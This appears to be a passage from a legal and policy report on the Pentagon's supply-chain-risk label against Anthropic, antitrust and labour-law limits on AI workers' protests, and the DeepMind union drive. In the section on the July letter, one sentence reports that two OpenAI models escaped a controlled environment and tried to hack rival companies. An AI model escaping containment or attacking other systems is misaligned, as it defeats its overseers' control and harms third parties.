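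Lin had given such incidents little weight. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation abroad.

The technology trade association CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, analyses the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Much depended on the word "manipulate", which the majority took to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the statute at deceptive and intentionally subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor would count as a risk if it were willing and able to enforce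 limits that the department thought unreasonable.

The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the department was responding to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not to its support for AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. In the majority's view, the president and the Secretary of War must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

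Unpredictability is a poor reason for singling out one supplier, although judges know less than the department about whether software will work in battle. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. If opacity and a lack of trust are enough to justify a designation, the department could designate almost any AI company that argues with it.

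### How both rulings can stand

Only the D.C. Circuit can review a section 4713 designation, so Lin could not overturn it. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not bind a court in California. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* noted in April, after the two preliminary rulings, that the courts reached different results partly because they applied different statutes. The definitions in the table support that view, since Anthropic fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary".

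The statutes do not explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution, since the same Constitution applies in both. For now, the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies, and with contractors on their other work.

Neither dispute is over. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal against Lin's judgment. The government had already appealed against her temporary order from March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

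On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Anthropic complained that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

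The brief from AI employees had little effect on either result. Lin cited the 38 signers twice as evidence that the punishment discouraged professional debate about AI. The government had not disputed the part of the retaliation claim that this evidence supported. Employees of Google and OpenAI also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit, which ruled against the side they supported.

### Could the government compel a company to supply AI?

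Before designating Anthropic, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The act also lets the government demand information, a power President Biden used in 2023 to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

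No court ruled on the threat to Anthropic, because Hegseth chose the designation instead. It is unsettled whether the act lets officials change what a company sells, or only decide who gets it first. Anthropic's red lines were contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing on the department's systems. Supplying the same model without those terms would have required no new software. But Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and a court would have to decide whether limits on use count as regular terms.

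An order to retrain Claude to refuse fewer requests would go further. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a retrained model might be a different product. Forced retraining could also lead to a free-speech claim. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* points out that language models are in a sense built from expression, including the written principles Anthropic uses to train Claude, but takes no position on whether such a claim would succeed.

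Even a valid order would bind only the company, so its engineers could still resign.

### What may rival companies agree to refuse?

Suppose the heads of three AI companies promise one another to reject any contract that allows autonomous targeting. This could solve the prisoner's dilemma in the two-firm example, but it might also break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies compete on contract terms as well as price. The government could sue to stop the agreement and claim three times any loss it suffered as a buyer.

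Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would make structures unsafe. In 1990 the Court ruled against about a hundred lawyers in Washington who had jointly stopped taking poor defendants' cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers called this a political protest, but the Court treated it as a boycott of a customer by competitors who wanted to raise their own pay.

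AI companies could answer that they were giving up money. In 1982 the Court protected a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi by people who wanted racial equality, not a commercial advantage. But those boycotters were mostly customers, whereas the AI companies would be competitors agreeing on what to sell. Each company would also benefit from knowing that the others could not take the work it refused. It is uncertain which of these precedents a court would follow.

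Companies are much freer to lobby together. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, competitors may jointly ask Congress for a law, petition an agency or file a brief. The doctrine does not protect a joint refusal to sell meant to pressure the government, so the Washington lawyers could not rely on it. Lower courts disagree about whether it covers joint requests to an agency acting as an ordinary buyer.

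A company may also refuse on its own, even if it expects its rivals to do the same. OpenAI's antitrust risk was fairly low when it asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms, because it was making a request to the government rather than an agreement with competitors. The Defense Production Act gives antitrust protection to some voluntary agreements between companies, but only if the government, whose terms the companies would be refusing, approves them.

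Workers who jointly withhold their own labour have a separate antitrust exemption, dating from the Clayton Act of 1914. Employees can therefore ask two companies to refuse the same terms, but executives could not safely use those employees to pass promises between the companies.

### When does labour law protect a protest?

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not stop a private company from dismissing someone for signing a letter. Employees' main protection is Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which lets them act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. An employer that dismisses them for this may have to rehire them and give them their lost pay. It does not normally pay a fine, so a large company risks little by dismissing a few people.

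In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), a paper company had stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter that criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed a proposed change to the Texas constitution. The Supreme Court held that Section 7 covers employees who support workers at other companies, or who try to improve their working conditions through legislatures and courts. A letter therefore does not lose protection just because people at both Google and OpenAI sign it. But the Court added that some causes are too remote from people's interests as employees to be protected.

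This is the main difficulty for protests about military AI. An engineer who objects to a model that selects targets is usually worried about the people it might kill, not about pay or conditions. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, decided that nursing-home employees who reported excessive heat to the state had no protection, because they acted out of concern for the residents.

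Employees can improve their legal position by connecting the product's use to their own work. They might ask for the right to decline military projects, to know what they are building, or to raise concerns without punishment. The employees who supported Anthropic in court warned about the effect on professional debate, a concern closer to their own jobs than a general objection to war would be.

Section 7 does not protect many of the most influential employees. The act excludes supervisors, who use independent judgement to assign work or to direct or discipline colleagues. Under a 1974 Supreme Court decision, it also excludes managers who shape company policy. Jeff Dean would almost certainly have had no protection as Google's chief scientist, while a senior engineer with no authority over colleagues might be protected. The act does not cover government employees either, and federal employees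 may not strike.

State law may help some of these employees. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, forbids employers to control employees' political activities by threatening their jobs. Lawyers can disagree about whether that covers a campaign against the employer's own contracts.

### The ban on secondary boycotts

Since 1947 federal law has forbidden unions to use strikes or threats to make one company stop doing business with another. Congress wanted to protect companies from disputes they had no part in. A union at a cloud-computing company may strike over pay there, for example, but not to make the company cut off an AI developer whose staff are in a separate dispute. Companies that lose money because a union breaks this law can sue the union.

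A union's boycott can be illegal even if its motive is political. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the International Longshoremen's Association told its members in January 1980 not to handle Soviet cargo. Allied International, an American company that imported Russian wood, lost business and sued. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the boycott was illegal, although the union wanted nothing from Allied or from the dockers' employers. In another case that year about the same boycott, the Court ruled that a judge could not order dockers back to work while an arbitrator considered whether they had broken their contract. A union may therefore have to pay damages for a political boycott that a court could not immediately stop.

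The ban applies to labour organisations and their agents, so it may not cover a few engineers acting on their own. But the act defines a labour organisation as any group in which employees take part and which exists at least partly to deal with employers about grievances or working conditions. If a lasting cross-company committee bargains over working conditions, its members are more likely to have Section 7 protection, but the committee is also more likely to fall under the ban.

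### Three engineers at three companies

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe write software at three AI companies that let the armed forces use their models to suggest targets. None of them is a supervisor or belongs to a union.

Employees who sign a public letter in their own time have a much stronger claim to legal protection if it asks for the right to move off weapons work without a penalty, as well as for human control over targeting. If it asks only for human control, their employers can argue that it has nothing to do with their interests as employees. The employees could lose protection by revealing secrets, or by attacking the product without mentioning their own working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had criticised their station's programmes in a leaflet that did not mention their dispute over a new contract.

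Employees who refuse to work on targeting but carry on with other tasks take a greater risk than if they went on strike, even though their action looks milder. The NLRB generally treats it as a partial strike, which Section 7 does not protect, because employees may not choose which duties to perform while drawing full pay. The East Kilbride workers' tactic of setting aside the Chilean engines would therefore be risky for American engineers.

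An individual may have other grounds for refusing. Federal civil-rights law requires employers to accommodate religious beliefs unless this would cause undue hardship, and it can cover moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. If Chloe were a pacifist, she could ask for a transfer. Ana would have a weaker case if she accepted most military work and objected to one contract. State law often protects people who refuse to break the law, but that is little help when a contract allows only lawful uses.

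Finally, all three stop work completely. Section 7 protects a full strike over working conditions. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1962, when it sided with seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop. But an employer may hire permanent replacements, and the strikers may have to wait for vacancies before returning.

Lawyers would disagree most about a strike aimed only at changing how the military uses AI. In 2008, after immigrants left work to join political marches, the NLRB's general counsel advised that employers could apply their normal attendance rules to such absences. Striking engineers could reply that their employers have the power to change their military contracts, whereas no employer could have changed immigration law. The companies would answer that choosing customers is a decision for managers.

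If the engineers had formed a labour organisation, the companies might also argue that the strike was a secondary boycott, meant to make the companies stop doing business with the Pentagon. The engineers would have a better defence than the longshoremen had, because the engineers' own employers negotiated the disputed terms. That defence would not work if Ben's group went on strike to make his company stop selling computing power to Ana's.

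## How much leverage do AI company employees have now?

Labour law protects some protests, but managers usually give in only if they expect to lose something by refusing. Employees of AI companies can still threaten such a loss because a few researchers are very hard to replace. But most of their colleagues have less job security than in 2018, and nobody has shown that resignations over military work slowed a company down.

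### What earlier studies credited

Belfield attributed AI activists' successes up to 2019 to scarce skills and a shared culture. Researchers attended the same few conferences, published on the same free websites and largely agreed about what they wanted. He used five conditions from labour economics to judge their bargaining power. The table gives his view of each condition and what he thought might change it.

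| Condition | View in 2020 | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Favourable: software needs constant upkeep, and companies that sell to the public fear bad publicity | Little |
| Structure of bargaining | Unfavourable: few unions, many non-disclosure agreements | Legal or financial help from outside groups, or new union laws |
| Kind of work | Favourable: companies need highly skilled staff and cannot run on a skeleton crew | A shift from research to routine implementation |
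| Job market | Favourable: demand for specialists exceeded supply | More graduates, unless demand grew as fast |
| Commitment to acting together | Fairly strong | A larger workforce with less in common |

Belfield cited a small British survey as evidence of AI workers' commitment. In it, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. The few known resignations over the 2026 Pentagon contracts amount to a much lower rate, but the survey covered every kind of harm and people's whole careers.

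Boag and colleagues objected that Belfield relied on a few famous examples and could not explain why some campaigns succeed and others fail. They drew on Jane McAlevey, who argues that workers win when they create a crisis for the employer, and that they need the support of a large majority to win hard fights. Google's employees won in 2018 with far less support than that, which fits her theory only because Google could give up the contract without losing much.

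Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied why employees protest, but not what makes their protests succeed. Ten of the 25 AI protests they catalogued opposed particular contracts. In their account, workers claim a say because a system harms them, because they built it, or because they know it better than anyone else. They class the letters against Project Maven and Microsoft's HoloLens contract as claims based on having built the technology. This explains why employees signed, but it does not by itself give managers a reason to concede.

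More protests by technology workers have not brought more success. Anway's *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* cites an archive that recorded one action by American technology workers in 2012 and nearly 70 in 2021. But Abdalla found that successes became rarer as companies retaliated more and signed contracts that they could not cancel under staff pressure. Of the 153 actions he counted at Google and Microsoft, only 22 concerned Palestine or opposed war, while 43 concerned pay, benefits or employment status.

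### Scarce researchers and less secure engineers

Belfield's paper opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that researchers should "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. Some of his own employees now make the same argument. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the laboratory worries about losing staff and has had no layoffs in years. Its sources include anonymous union supporters, who have reason to emphasise their own strength.

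Other technology workers have lost job security. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) counts close to 400,000 layoffs in the industry since the start of 2025, more than 150,000 of them in the first half of 2026. Meta dismissed about a tenth of its workforce in May. Dan Freedman, an engineer who has spent 14 years at Google, told Bansal that colleagues used to have several other jobs to choose from and no longer do.

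The two accounts can both be true if a company's leading researchers and its ordinary engineers face different job markets. That would support Alex Turner's decision to seek out Jeff Dean instead of collecting another thousand names. But a campaign that depends on a few leading researchers is fragile, because the company can offer them bonuses to stay, as Turner recognised.

Competition for staff also gives employees more influence over one employer than over the armed forces. A researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI may hurt Google, but the Pentagon buys from both. It loses that person's help only if they join a company that refuses its terms or leave the field. At least seven companies had agreements with the Pentagon by May 2026, so most of the obvious moves were from one military supplier to another.

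Pay in shares makes leaving expensive. Suppose an engineer will receive $400,000 in company stock over the next two years if she stays. A rival that hires her may make up the loss, but nobody will if she leaves the industry on principle. The shares also give her a personal interest in the company's revenue, including its military revenue. Colleagues on work visas have even more to lose, and the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some of Google's American staff, is asking the company to protect them.

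### What AI tools do to a refusal

AI now writes much of the code at the leading developers, which may reduce the number of willing employees a company needs for military work. Suppose that adapting a model for an army takes 100 engineers, and 45 of them refuse. The work falls behind because only 55 are left. If AI tools let 50 engineers do the same job, the remaining 55 are enough, and the objectors can no longer delay it by refusing.

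The tools could instead increase the leverage of the researchers who decide what to build. If each of them directs more work than before, the company loses more when one leaves. Automation may therefore concentrate leverage among fewer employees before it reduces their total leverage. DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable too.

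At Meta, employees have objected to helping with the automation. More than 1,600 signed a petition against a programme that records their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models. Meta kept the programme running but made a minor concession in June, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, as Bansal reports.

### Have departures slowed a company?

Employees can influence a company by threatening to leave, even before anyone resigns. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that employees' leverage had never been very direct and came from pointing out problems and making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth. Former and current staff also told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened that leverage.

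Nobody has published evidence that the departures over the Pentagon contracts slowed a company. Such evidence might be a missed release, a postponed contract or an internal memo blaming a delay on resignations. Some damage may be hard to see, since a company cannot easily count the researchers who never apply.

Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind over its military work, thinks a strike would be more powerful. She told Steinhorn that companies could not withstand one by the people who maintain Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, but that staff were not close to striking. Models already running would keep answering requests during a short strike. A long one could delay the next model, and the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release.

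### Use that employees cannot see

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that the people who work on an AI system are often the only ones close enough to notice harm early. They lose that advantage on a classified network, because most of them are not allowed to see what officers ask a model or how they use the answers. The US government generally gives security clearances only to American citizens, which excludes many of DeepMind's staff in London.

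Secrecy also weakens any limits in the contract, because a company cannot object to misuse that it never learns about. Business records like those Microsoft examined when it investigated Israel's defence ministry might show how much computing the Pentagon bought, but not whether an analyst used a model to choose a target.

This is why the Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April asked him to refuse all classified work, not just particular uses. They saw no other way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too*.

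General-purpose models also make it harder for employees to refuse only military work. The East Kilbride workers could tell which engines were Chilean, and Google's employees in 2018 could name the contract they opposed. In 2026, an engineer who makes Gemini better at interpreting images may be helping radiologists, advertisers and intelligence analysts all at once. There is no separate military project to refuse, so the engineer would have to stop working on the product altogether.

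Some tasks remain clearly military, such as installing a model on a classified network, adjusting its safety filters for the government or working alongside officers. But a company needs few people for these jobs and can choose those who are willing. A right to refuse military projects would therefore let some employees follow their consciences but do little to limit the armed forces.

Inspectors with security clearances could check how the military uses a model without revealing operations to the rest of the staff. The Pentagon would have to agree to admit them, and it has good reasons for secrecy. Google would struggle to get this access now because it has signed a contract that gives it no veto over lawful operations.

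### The union campaign at DeepMind

DeepMind's employees in London are trying to gain more permanent leverage. Their campaign began in February 2025, after Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report.

Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found in *Unlikely Organizers* that protests over social issues make activism over pay and conditions more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They suggest this happens because protesters build solidarity with one another and come into conflict with managers. DeepMind only partly fits this pattern, because its staff turned to a union but kept their original cause.

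In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind had backed a bid for recognition. Some headlines said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise, but only CWU members had voted, and Nolan's report does not say how many there were. The workers asked Google to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, as their representatives. They gave it ten working days to agree or to accept mediated talks. They wanted:

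- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of Google's promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds

The CWU said that the wider campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini.

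Google held meetings with employees and the unions, but they did not reach an agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, complained that managers had left the talks to personnel staff, who treated them as a formality. DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to opponents of the union as well as supporters.

On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British public body that rules on disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, when Steinhorn wrote that it was coming "soon", and no one had announced a date.

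Estimates of how many people the union would represent range from about 1,000 (Nolan and Bot Mutiny) to 1,200 (Steinhorn). If the two sides disagree about who belongs to the group, the committee may have to decide. It was doing this for British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, this autumn. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) lists a hearing on 29 October and a decision expected on 20 November, so this step alone can take weeks.

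Steinhorn reports that the union will win if more people vote for it than against it. Supporters hope more than half of the 1,200 staff will vote. At that turnout, they could win with just over 300 votes, about a quarter of the workforce. That would be a modest mandate, but a ballot would count opponents, which an open letter does not. It would also let people support the union without revealing their names to managers.

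A new law has made it easier for British unions to recruit. Since 30 October they have had a legal right to enter workplaces, and employers who keep refusing them entry can face fines of up to £500,000. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) describes an access agreement between Google, which has more than 7,000 staff in Britain, and another union, Prospect. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI at work, but its stated aims do not include military contracts.

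### What would Google have to negotiate?

Winning the ballot would not force Google to discuss those contracts. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, an employer that has to recognise a union must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, and over other subjects only if both sides agree to add them. The employer does not have to reach an agreement with the union.

According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's lawyers argue that staff can negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. The law covers all pay, not just holiday pay, but the company appears to be right about the contracts. A recognised union can also request information it needs for bargaining, but the employer need not disclose anything that would harm national security.

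Employers can agree to more than the law requires. In 2021 engineers at the software company Glitch signed what Boag and colleagues call the first collective agreement for their profession. It covered basic labour rights, discrimination and the company's responsibility for its products, but had no rules on wages. Google has far more military revenue at stake than Glitch had, so it would probably refuse a similar agreement or demand more in return.

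The right to refuse projects on moral grounds is the demand closest to an ordinary term of employment, which could matter legally if the staff went on strike. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup Final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because the dispute was not about the members' terms of employment.

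Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have succeeded if it had first asked for a contract clause excusing its members from such broadcasts. A judge in Britain's highest court later doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an employment dispute simply by demanding a clause. DeepMind's staff would still have a better case for striking over their right to refuse military work than to end Google's contracts.

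Union recognition would cover only staff in Britain, and Google could give military work to its American employees. British law also doesn't protect strikes in support of workers at another employer. But staff at different companies could make the same demand at the same time, each group in a dispute with its own employer. A Meta employee in London is already recruiting colleagues through a branch of the CWU, although the main complaint there is surveillance at work. DeepMind's organisers hope British staff of OpenAI and Anthropic will follow their example.

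### The July letter on the pace of development

One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's danger to humanity than about contracts with war departments. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about that danger. They urged the US government to give safety and security work more time to keep up with advances in AI, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a controlled environment and tried to hack rival companies.

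The July letter's signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and included vice presidents at Meta and Google. They were more willing to give their names than the early signers of February's joint letter on military AI. Employees of competing companies had now organised two large letters within five months. WFTV's report mentions no response from the government.

The July signers probably took less risk than employees who seek limits on military AI. They asked the government to act, so they did not have to oppose their own employers or refuse any work. A rule that slowed every American developer would also not shift business from one company to another. Employees who want limits on military AI are asking their companies to give up revenue and confront a government that has already punished Anthropic for refusing. The July letter is good evidence that staff at rival companies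 can find one another and agree on a text, but weaker evidence that they would jointly stop work.
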